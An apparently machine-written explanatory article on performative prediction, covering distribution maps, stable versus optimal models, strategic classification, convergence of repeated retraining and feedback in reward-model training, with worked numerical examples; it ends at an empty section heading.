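# Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning: models that change the data they are retrained on

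## What does it mean for a prediction to change its own data?

Performative prediction is an area of machine learning theory about models whose use changes the data they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something. Saying "I promise," for example, is making a promise. Similarly, a prediction is performative if people act on it and their actions change the outcome. Forecasts about people are often performative, while weather forecasts mostly aren't, since carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. This matters for machine learning because developers keep retraining deployed models on new data, which has been influenced by the model in use when it was collected.

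The standard example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field when its first version appeared in 2020. A bank trains a model on past loans. If the model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Someone who could have repaid the loan at 6 per cent may default at 14. The prediction is self-fulfilling, and the applicant's risk at the new rate is even higher than the model predicted, so the model now underestimates how often the applicants it marked as high-risk will default.

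Other predictions defeat themselves. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation app finds that a small country road is faster and recommends it to everyone, so the country road jams. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes medical cases of both kinds. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. If a model gives a patient little chance of survival, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The second case makes the model harder to check, because the death makes the prediction look correct in the hospital's records.

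### Risk on a distribution that moves

Ordinary supervised learning has no room for any of this. It starts from a fixed distribution D of data points z, where each z is usually a pair (x, y) of features and outcome. A model with parameters θ has a loss ℓ(z; θ) on each point, and its risk is the average loss:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D.

Training means looking for the θ with the lowest risk. Perdomo and colleagues change one thing. They replace the fixed D by a function D(·), the distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that appears once that model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment causes:

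PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

Now θ appears twice, in the loss and in the distribution that generates the data. Changing θ changes how well the model fits a given distribution, and it also changes the distribution.

A simple example from the same paper illustrates this effect. The original is about a biased coin, but it can be restated as a bank predicting loan defaults. Each applicant has one feature, x, which is +1 for a patchy payment record and −1 for a clean one. With no model in use, the probability of default is 1/2 + μx. The model predicts 1/2 + θx, and deploying it changes the true probability to 1/2 + μx + εθx, so ε sets how strongly outcomes respond to the prediction.

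When μ = 0.2, the best fit on the old data is θ = 0.2, which gives forecasts of 70 per cent for patchy records and 30 per cent for clean ones. The expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Deploying that model with ε = 0.2 moves the true default rates to 74 and 26 per cent. The forecasts are now off by four points in each group, but the performative risk falls to 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.04² = 0.194, because outcomes have become more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the forecast instead pushes outcomes the other way, as in the traffic case, the rates move to 66 and 34 per cent. The forecasts are again off by four points, but the risk rises to 0.226.

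So a falling loss does not show that the forecasts have become better calibrated. The meaning of "a good model" also becomes unclear. It could be a model that best fits the data it causes (performatively stable) or one with the lowest performative risk (performatively optimal), and in general these are different models.

### What the map leaves out

Writing D(θ) requires a strong assumption. As Perdomo and colleagues state it, deploying the same model at two different times must give the same distribution of data. The population therefore reacts to each model as if no other had come before it, and nothing except the deployed model can change the distribution.

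The map also leaves out how long people take to react. D(θ) is the distribution after they have finished reacting, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note how much the time this takes can vary: traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to work out what a new scoring model rewards. In some later versions of the theory, part of the previous period's data carries over into the next.

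Another idealization is that D depends on the model's exact parameters. Hardly anybody outside the bank sees these, and borrowers react to the interest rate instead. Izzo and colleagues, quoted in the survey, remark that people will rarely react to particular parameters unless the population "consists mostly of data scientists".

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has mapped D(θ) in full for a real case. Doing so would require deploying many models in turn on the same population and recording the effect of each, which is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments instead add a simulated reaction to a real but static dataset. The theorems are mathematically sound, but how well D(θ) describes any given bank or platform is mostly an open empirical question.

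The assumption that only the model moves the data is plainly false of most places where people use models. Populations age, laws change, prices rise. A self-induced distribution shift is a change in the data distribution caused by deploying the model that is trained on it; the literature also calls it endogenous, and calls drift that would have happened anyway exogenous. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both into one formula. At time t the data come from

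D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. With α_t = 0 this is the original framework. With α_t = 1 the model has no influence at all.

A difference between last year's training data and this year's is not, by itself, evidence of a feedback loop. The no-memory assumption suggests a rough check, which is to keep the same model in place and see whether the data keep changing. If they do, either something else is changing them or people have not finished reacting to the model.

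### Inputs, outcomes, or both

A deployed model can change which inputs it receives or the outcome that follows a given input. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A triage system may change which patients come to the hospital and when, without changing the link between symptoms and illness. A readmission model that triggers follow-up care leaves a patient's features at discharge unchanged but lowers the chance of readmission for a patient with those features.

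Kim and Perdomo (2022) introduced the term "outcome performativity" for cases like the readmission example in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. Their example is the early warning system that many American school districts use to estimate each student's chance of graduating. A prediction can bring a student extra help, which may change whether they graduate, but it cannot change their past test scores. Formally, the features x come from a fixed distribution, the model assigns a prediction ŷ, and the outcome y is 1 with probability p\*(x, ŷ). *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses essentially the same definition and allows the predictor to be a human expert or a machine.

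This makes accuracy a strange goal. Suppose a student would graduate with probability 0.4 if left alone and 0.8 with help. The system correctly flags the student as high risk, the school helps, and four times out of five the flag looks like a mistake. A model retrained on the resulting data, with no record of who got help, will learn that students like this one usually graduate. Recording the predictions is not enough, because a single fixed model gives each x only one ŷ. Its data contain no cases of the same kind of student with the other prediction, so p\*(x, ŷ) can be learned for only one of the two predictions at each x. Kim and Perdomo avoid this problem by assuming that the learner has some data in which the predictions were made at random.

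Outcome performativity also requires that what happens to a person depend only on the prediction for that person, not on predictions for others. A school with a limited budget violates this condition because helping one student leaves less help for the others. Navigation violates it completely because a driver's travel time depends on what the app recommended to all the other drivers.

Many systems change both inputs and outcomes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch. The platform displays videos with high predictions prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Prominence can also change which videos people come across, and therefore which ones enter the next training set.

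### Strategic classification

The best-studied special case concerns inputs. In strategic classification the people whom a model scores know how it works and alter their features to get a better score. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, lays it out as a game. The decision-maker commits to a rule and announces it. Each applicant looks at the rule and at their own features x, and reports whatever altered features x′ give the largest value of

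u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

the benefit of the new score minus the cost of the change. The decision-maker then applies the rule to x′.

This fully specifies the distribution map. Each data point is a person from the original population whose features have changed to their best response to θ. In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants want a low predicted risk of default, so the benefit is −θ·x′, and the cost is the squared distance ‖x′ − x‖² divided by 2ε. Maximizing benefit minus cost gives x′ = x − εθ for the features people can change. If the model puts a weight of 0.5 on each open credit line and ε is 2, every applicant closes one line before applying.

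In this simulation, the outcome y stays the same. An applicant with one fewer credit line is as likely to default as before, but the bank's model is somewhat less able to distinguish applicants who will default from those who won't. This is why Kim and Perdomo say outcome performativity does not cover strategic classification.

Some reactions to a rule are real improvements rather than tricks. Podimata contrasts a student who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who studies harder. Both raise their scores, but only the second becomes a better candidate, so the outcome changes along with the features. The decision-maker may not be able to distinguish the two students by their features alone.

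### The question before machine learning

Economists worried about this long before there were models to retrain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, begin with Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in his 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that made the forecast false. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for the opposite case. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, Merton meant a belief that starts out false and produces the behaviour that makes it true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors who believe that a sound bank is about to fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

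Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon replied separately the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and Simon about election polls, but they made the same argument. Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome after people read it, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero. At ŷ = 0 the gap cannot be negative, since no outcome lies below 0, and at ŷ = 1 it cannot be positive, since no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, the gap must therefore be zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1, and that forecast will be correct when published.

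Suppose some voters drift towards the underdog, so that a candidate's vote share is R(ŷ) = 0.66 − 0.2ŷ, where ŷ is the share a pollster publishes as a forecast. If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 54 per cent, but a forecast of 55 per cent comes true. At least one correct forecast must exist here because the vote share varies continuously with the forecast. Without continuity, there may be none. For example, if everyone avoids a road whenever the forecast puts its traffic at half of capacity or more, and everyone takes it otherwise, then no single forecast can be right, because a high forecast empties the road and a low one sends everyone onto it.

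The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster may still be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public believes the forecaster, and that each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a richer model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

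Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomize can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if outcomes respond to the predictions in jumps and the forecaster does not know how they respond. Calibrated means, roughly, that of all the events given a 70 per cent chance, 70 per cent happen. Morgenstern was therefore wrong about whether valid forecasts are possible. However, such predictions can match the outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation between cases, so a valid forecast may be of little use.

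Perdomo and colleagues brought the question into machine learning in 2020 and changed the problem itself. In the 1950s papers, one central forecast acted on a whole economy or electorate, whereas a credit model makes a separate prediction for each person. A credit model also has a limited form, perhaps a straight line, so it may be unable to make a perfect forecast even in principle. And people can change their features as well as the outcome.

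### Policies, reward models and two kinds of shift

The same loop arises when the learner is a policy instead of a predictor. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers train it to raise its expected reward rather than to lower a loss, where the reward is a number that scores the results of its actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the actions are the possible responses. If deploying a policy changes later situations or the rewards for actions in them, its training data depend on the policy just as D(θ) depends on θ.

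Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so developers usually estimate the reward from human choices. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks one. A reward model r is trained on many such comparisons to score responses. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring A to B equal r(x, A) − r(x, B). If 75 people in 100 pick A, the log-odds are ln(75/25), or about 1.1, so the fitted reward of A is about 1.1 higher than that of B. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing. Developers then train the language model to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same language model before this stage. If the penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another,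 the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/τ). Suppose the reference model produces only A and B, equally often. The best policy then produces A 75 per cent of the time with τ = 1, and 90 per cent of the time with τ = 0.5.

If we deploy that last policy and collect new comparisons between pairs of its own responses, only 18 per cent of pairs set an A against a B, down from half under the reference model, and 81 per cent set one A against another. People's taste has not changed, since 75 in 100 still pick A when shown an A and a B. This is response shift, a change in which outputs people are asked to judge. Preference shift is a change in how people judge the same outputs. If a year of reading responses like A makes people fonder of them, so that 85 in 100 now pick A from the same pair, the fitted reward gap grows from 1.1 to about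 1.7. Perdomo and colleagues include a similar effect, recommendations that shape preferences, among their first examples.

In the terms used for banks and schools, response shift changes the inputs and preference shift changes the outcome for a given input. Preference shift differs slightly from outcome performativity in Kim and Perdomo's sense, because a person's choice between two responses may depend on everything that person has read from the model, not only on the pair in view. It may also break the assumption that the same model always leads to the same data, since people whose tastes have changed may not change back when an old model returns. To tell the two shifts apart, a developer can keep a fixed set of old pairs and ask people to compare them again. Response shift cannot alter the answers to those pairs, so if the answers change, the cause may be preference shift or ordinary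 drift in taste. Separating those requires a comparison with similar people who have not been using the model.

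## How does a stable model differ from an optimal one?

To separate the two roles that θ plays in the performative risk, Perdomo and colleagues let a different model fill each of them. They define the decoupled performative risk as

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(θ).

The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the loss of model θ′ on the data that deploying θ causes. A bank can estimate it for any θ′ without deploying θ′, by using θ′ to score the loans it made under θ. If the two models are the same, it equals the ordinary performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

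A model θ_S is performatively stable if no θ′ has a lower DPR(θ_S, θ′) than θ_S itself. The data stay fixed at D(θ_S) and only the model varies. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if no θ has a lower DPR(θ, θ) than θ_O does. Each candidate is evaluated on the data it would cause, so the data vary with the model.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) matches stable and optimal models with two kinds of equilibrium in game theory. Stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. Optimal models correspond to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one side commits first and allows for the other's reaction. A bank's model is stable if it is the best one for applicants as they now behave, but to choose an optimal model, the bank must also consider how applicants would behave under every other model.

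### The biased coin in full

The biased coin example, restated above as a bank that sorts applicants by payment record, can be solved exactly. Here s replaces μ, b replaces ε, and X is +1 for a patchy record and −1 for a clean one. The model predicts that an applicant will default with probability 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + sX + bθX. The stable signal s is how much the record matters without any model, and the feedback coefficient b is how strongly the prediction affects outcomes.

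Suppose the bank has deployed θ and is considering θ′. For a patchy record the true default rate is p = 1/2 + s + bθ, and the new forecast would be q = 1/2 + θ′. The expected squared error for a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is noise that no forecast can remove, and the second is the squared miss. Substituting p and q gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = 1/4 − 2(s + bθ)θ′ + θ′²,

and clean records give the same expression by symmetry.

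To find the stable point, hold θ fixed and minimize over θ′. The minimum is at θ′ = s + bθ, which is therefore the model that retraining produces from data collected under θ. A stable model must return itself, so θ = s + bθ, and

θ_S = s/(1 − b).

To find the optimum, set θ′ = θ first and minimize afterwards:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2sθ + (1 − 2b)θ²,

which is lowest at

θ_O = s/(1 − 2b), as long as b is below 1/2.

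The two calculations differ only in when we set θ′ equal to θ. The one for the optimal model has an extra factor of 2 in front of b because changing θ there changes the default rate as well as the forecast.

If s = 0.2 and b = 0.25, a bank that ignores feedback fits its old data and chooses θ = 0.2. The stable model is θ = 0.2/0.75 ≈ 0.267, and the optimal one is θ = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The table gives each model's loss on the data that each of them causes.

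| Deployed model (causes the data) | Loss of θ′ = 0.2 | Loss of θ′ = 0.267 | Loss of θ′ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 (ignores feedback) | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.210 |
| θ = 0.267 (stable) | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| θ = 0.4 (optimal) | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.170 |

The performative risks, 0.190, 0.179 and 0.170, are on the diagonal. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the full version of this table, with a row and a column for every possible model, as a surface. A stable model is the lowest point in its own row, and the optimal model is the lowest point on the diagonal.

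The stable model here is not optimal, since its risk is 0.179 and another model has a risk of 0.170. The optimal model is not stable either. On the data it causes, the best fit is s + bθ = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, with a loss of 0.160. A bank that retrained would therefore replace the optimal model with θ = 0.3 and expect its loss to fall from 0.170 to 0.160. Once applicants had reacted to the new model, the loss would be 0.175. Further retraining would move θ towards 0.267 and the loss towards 0.179. Each update reduces the loss on the current data but increases it once applicants react.

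So neither property implies the other. If s is not zero, the two models in this example are the same only when b = 0, meaning that predictions have no influence. By definition, though, the optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's.

### Why the optimum exaggerates

For applicants with patchy records, the stable model predicts a default rate of 76.7 per cent, and 76.7 per cent of them default. The optimal model predicts 90 per cent, and 80 per cent default. It seems odd that the optimal model performs better, since its prediction is ten points too high and the stable model's is exactly right.

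*Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) explains the difference by splitting the performative risk into two parts. The misfit is how much worse the model does than the best model for the same data. The noise is the loss of that best model, which measures how hard the data are to predict. The stable model has no misfit, so its whole loss is noise, 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.179. The optimal model has a misfit of 0.1² = 0.01, but its noise is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, because a coin that lands one way 80 per cent of the time is easier to predict. Its total loss is therefore 0.17.

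Raising the forecast slightly above the stable model's adds very little error, because the error from a miss grows with its square. If the bank raises its forecast from 76.7 to 80 per cent, the true default rate rises to 77.5. The miss of 2.5 points adds about 0.0006 to the risk, while the noise falls by about 0.0045. Raising the forecast further continues to lower the risk until 90 per cent, where the next small step would add as much error from the miss as it removes in noise. With stronger feedback the optimum is more extreme. At b = 0.3 the lowest-risk model assigns every applicant with a patchy record a 100 per cent chance of default, and 85 per cent of them do default.

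If predictions are self-defeating, the optimal model understates the true rate instead. With b = −0.25, the stable model correctly predicts 66 per cent, whereas the optimal one predicts 63.3 per cent when the true rate is 66.7. Strong forecasts would push outcomes towards 50 per cent, so the optimal model makes weaker ones.

Cases like the coin are common. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters who earn a score for each prediction. A strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the highest expected score, provided the forecast has no influence on the outcome. They proved that when forecasts do have influence, every such rule has cases where exactly one forecast would come true but a different one scores higher. They also proved that if the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn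 at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent. In their simulations with a squared-error rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

### When there is no stable model

An optimal model can exist where no stable one does. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, with no features and squared-error loss. Every outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the best fit to the data is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No θ is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Each new model fits its training data perfectly but has the maximum loss of 1 once deployed. The optimal choice is θ = 1/2, whose loss is 1/4.

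This is the same failure as with the road that empties whenever it is forecast to be busy, and the jump at 1/2 causes it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model must exist if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters come from a closed and bounded set, and the data distribution moves by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the model. These conditions rule out jumps, but jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. They cite data from Wisconsin's public schools in which the graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

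The institution can get around the problem by choosing at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes. In the example above, choosing between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.499 with equal probability produces zeros and ones equally often. The average loss is about 0.2505, and the best single model would have had an average loss of 0.25 on those data, so the mixture is very nearly stable.

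A stable model may also fail to exist even without a jump. In a more general setting that includes predicting how long people watch a video, Hardt found that the stable prediction has the same form as the coin's, the signal divided by one minus the feedback. If the feedback is exactly 1 and the signal is not zero, the formula divides by zero and no prediction is stable. For example, if a video's own appeal is worth two minutes of watch time, its predicted watch time rises by two minutes at every retraining.

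### What stability certifies

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an easy test for stability. The developer collects data under the deployed model, fits the best model to those data, and checks whether the new model does better on them than the deployed one. Optimality has no such test, because data collected under one model do not generally show how another would perform if it were deployed.

A stable model fits the outcomes it causes, which is not guaranteed for a model trained only on old data. In the coin example this means exact calibration, but in general it means only that no model of the same form fits them better. If the bank fits a straight line to a curved relationship, a stable model can still be wrong about many individual applicants.

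A stable model can have a higher loss than another model when each is measured on the data it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data contains no evidence against the model. In the middle row of the table, the optimal model has a loss of 0.197 on the data that the stable model causes, while the stable model has a loss of 0.179. A bank that compared the two on its existing records would therefore reject the better model.

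A stable model can be the worst one available. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic consider the same coin with s = 0, so that payment records have no bearing on default until the bank acts on them. The performative risk is then 1/4 + (1 − 2b)θ², and the stable model is θ = 0, which predicts 50 per cent for everybody. If b is between 1/2 and 1, every other model has a lower risk. With b = 0.75, for example, the stable model has a risk of 0.25, while θ = 0.4 has a risk of 0.17. But θ = 0.4 lowers the risk by making a meaningless feature predictive, so that applicants with patchy records now default 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent.

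Perdomo gives a more extreme example, in which the true probability of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50 per cent than the forecast, except that when the forecast is exactly 50 per cent, the true probability is 51 per cent. Always forecasting 0 per cent, or always forecasting 100 per cent, gives a squared loss of only 0.01. A forecaster who randomizes between 50 per cent and a value slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, and therefore almost stable, but has a loss of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

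Stability also doesn't mean that anyone is better off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with better predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help. More of them die, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

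Such a model can be stable, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with slow tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast tumours survive with treatment, but only 25 per cent of those with fast tumours survive without it. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 50 per cent. After one round of retraining, the model predicts 60 and 25 per cent, the same patients go untreated, and the predictions are correct from then on. The squared loss, which measures forecast error and not deaths, even falls for the untreated group, from 0.24 to 0.19, because their deaths are easier to predict. Perdomo notes that a developer could choose a loss that rewards the outcome itself, but then a low loss would no longer mean that the predictions are accurate.

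There may also be several stable forecasts with very different consequences. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response function used in the example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each make a run exactly as likely as predicted. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts have the same squared loss, 0.09, although the bank will probably survive only under the first. The performative optimum under squared loss is a forecast of 100 per cent. Its loss is only 0.054, but it is even worse for depositors because it causes a run with probability 94.6 per cent.

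## When does repeated retraining settle down?

Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, but a developer who starts with a different model may never reach a stable one. The standard procedure, defined by Perdomo and colleagues, is repeated risk minimization. The developer deploys a model θ, collects data from D(θ), finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, deploys it, and repeats. In symbols, the next model is the θ′ that minimizes DPR(θ, θ′).

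In the coin example, each round of retraining replaces θ by s + bθ. With s = 0.2 and b = 0.25, a bank that starts at θ = 0, predicting 50 per cent for everyone, moves to 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, approaching the stable value of 0.2667. Each round leaves a quarter of the previous distance to the stable value, because b = 0.25. After three rounds the forecasts are within half a percentage point of the stable ones. If predictions are self-defeating, with b = −0.25, θ moves to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1625 and 0.1594, alternating above and below the stable value of 0.16.

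### Sensitivity, smoothness and curvature

For models in general, convergence depends on how far the data move when the model changes, and on how far the fitted model moves when the data change. The first of these requires a distance between distributions. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

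W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 turns 2.5 per cent of the applicants with patchy records from repayers into defaulters, and 2.5 per cent of those with clean records from defaulters into repayers. Repaying (0) and defaulting (1) are one unit apart, so the distribution moves by 0.025, and ε equals b.

The other two constants describe the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to θ at a given data point measures how strongly that point affects the fit. The loss is β-jointly smooth if this slope changes by at most β per unit change in the data point or the model. The loss is strongly convex with constant m if it curves upwards in θ at least as much as the parabola (m/2)θ². It then has a single lowest point, and its slope steepens by at least m per unit of distance from that point. For squared loss in the coin example, β and m are both 2.

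### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that if ε is below m/β, retraining converges from any starting model to a unique stable point. After t rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εβ/m)^t times the starting distance. In the coin example εβ/m equals b, so the bound matches the rate calculated above. Reducing the distance about a thousandfold takes ten rounds if it shrinks by a factor of 0.5 each round, and 66 rounds if the factor is 0.9.

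The proof compares the results of retraining from two models, θ and θ′. We write G(θ) for the model that fits D(θ) best, and ignore best fits at the edge of the allowed range.

1. By sensitivity, the distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. By smoothness, the average slope of the loss at any given model differs between the two distributions by at most β times that distance. At G(θ′) the slope on D(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the lowest point there. Its slope on D(θ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
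3. By strong convexity, the slope on D(θ) grows by at least m per unit of distance from the lowest point, G(θ). So G(θ′) is at most (εβ/m)‖θ − θ′‖ away from G(θ).
4. If εβ/m is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together by a fixed factor. Such a map is called a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads there from anywhere. A fixed point of retraining is a stable model.

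A developer can run this procedure without knowing anything about D(θ), but needs a value for ε to check in advance that it will converge.

### Why each condition is needed

The loss's curvature matters even when people hardly react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the linear loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equals εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, so are the outcomes, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcomes negative, which moves the lowest loss to θ = 1. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, unless it starts exactly at the stable point, 0. Because a linear loss has no curvature, a change in the sign of the outcomes moves the best θ from one end of the range to the other, even when the outcomes are tiny.

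Regularization can fix this. Adding a penalty (λ/2)θ² to the loss, where λ is the regularization strength, makes the next model −(εβ/λ)θ, so retraining converges to 0 if λ is larger than εβ. With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, each model has half the magnitude of the previous one and the opposite sign.

Smoothness is also necessary. In another example, the loss is strongly convex but has a kink where its slope changes abruptly, and outcomes are again εθ. For any positive ε, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) (−5 when ε = 0.1) if the kinked part has a large enough weight.

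The limit on ε cannot be any higher. With squared loss, where m = β, if every outcome is 1 + εθ, the next model is also 1 + εθ. At ε = 1 no stable model exists, as in the earlier example of predicted watch time. At ε = 1.5 a stable model exists at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, each further from −2 than the last.

The three constants are worst-case values, set by the most extreme pair of models or data points, so retraining may still settle when the condition fails.

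### Retraining a credit model in simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested this on 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45 per cent of them from people who had defaulted. A logistic regression turned a weighted sum of ten features into a probability of default. The simulated applicants could change three of the features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. After each deployment, the applicants shifted these three features from x to x − εθ, as described earlier. The same applicant's features under two models, θ and θ′, therefore differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the sensitivity is at most ε.

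Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, both changeable, the models oscillated when ε was large and settled close to the performative optimum when it was small.

Of the values of ε in the experiment, the theorem covers only 0.01. The regularization gave m = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee's upper limit on ε is at most 0.027. At 0.027, an applicant changes a feature with a weight of 1 by less than 3 per cent of a standard deviation. The experiment is evidence that the guarantee is cautious, at least for this dataset, but it used a formula for the applicants' reaction, so it cannot show how large ε is for real borrowers.

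### Small steps and small samples

Developers often adjust a model a little instead of refitting it completely. In repeated gradient descent, each round moves θ one step down the slope of the loss on the current data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this also converges to the stable point, but even for very small steps their proof has a stricter condition: ε must be below m/(β + m), which in the coin example is 1/2 instead of 1. They left open whether gradient steps are really more fragile. In their simulation, gradient steps converged for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the condition. Lee and Zrnic later proved that steps of a suitable size converge whenever ε is below m/β, so the stricter limit came from the first analysis and not from the method.

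The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution D(θ). With a finite sample, the original guarantee requires ε to be below m/(2β). It also requires a number of records per round that grows like (1/(εδ))^k, where δ is the desired distance from the stable point and k is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ten features and one outcome, k is 11, so if εδ = 0.1, each round needs 100 billion records, ignoring constant factors.

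Farina and Perdomo get a far better guarantee by changing the procedure. The developer fits each new model to all the data so far, and at the end chooses at random among all the models deployed. For a strongly convex loss, after T rounds, the expected loss of this mixture exceeds that of the best single model on the data the mixture causes by at most a constant times (log T + 1)/T. This bound does not depend directly on the number of features, and each round needs only one record. However, only the mixture is guaranteed to be stable, and a developer who needs a single stable model cannot always extract one from it.

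### Predictions instead of parameters

The strong convexity requirement excludes neural networks, since their loss usually has many separate low points. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how different two networks are, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not the predictions people react to.

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore let the data distribution depend on the prediction function. The loss must be strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error always is, but not necessarily in the model's parameters. Sensitivity, ε, now measures how much the distribution changes relative to the average change in predictions. Retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/m is below 1, where m is the strong convexity constant, M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction,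 and C, which is at least 1, allows for changes in the mix of features.

This proof needs a stricter measure of how far the data move than the Wasserstein distance. Mofakhami and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, an average of squared relative differences in probability. It is infinite if one model produces data points that are impossible under another, so the proof doesn't cover the credit simulation, where all the applicants shift to new feature values. They instead simulate people who, if they are likely to be rejected, redraw some of their features from the original population, much as someone might reword a social media post that a filter had blocked. Neural networks retrained on real data with this simulated reaction reached stable predictions.

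Even in the simple coin example, with default rates between 10 and 90 per cent, the condition under the stricter measure guarantees convergence only for b up to about 0.3. Retraining actually converges for any b between −1 and 1. The theorem also assumes that the average of two possible prediction functions is a possible prediction function. This is generally false for networks of a fixed size, and the theorem then guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable model.

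### Can older data speed it up?

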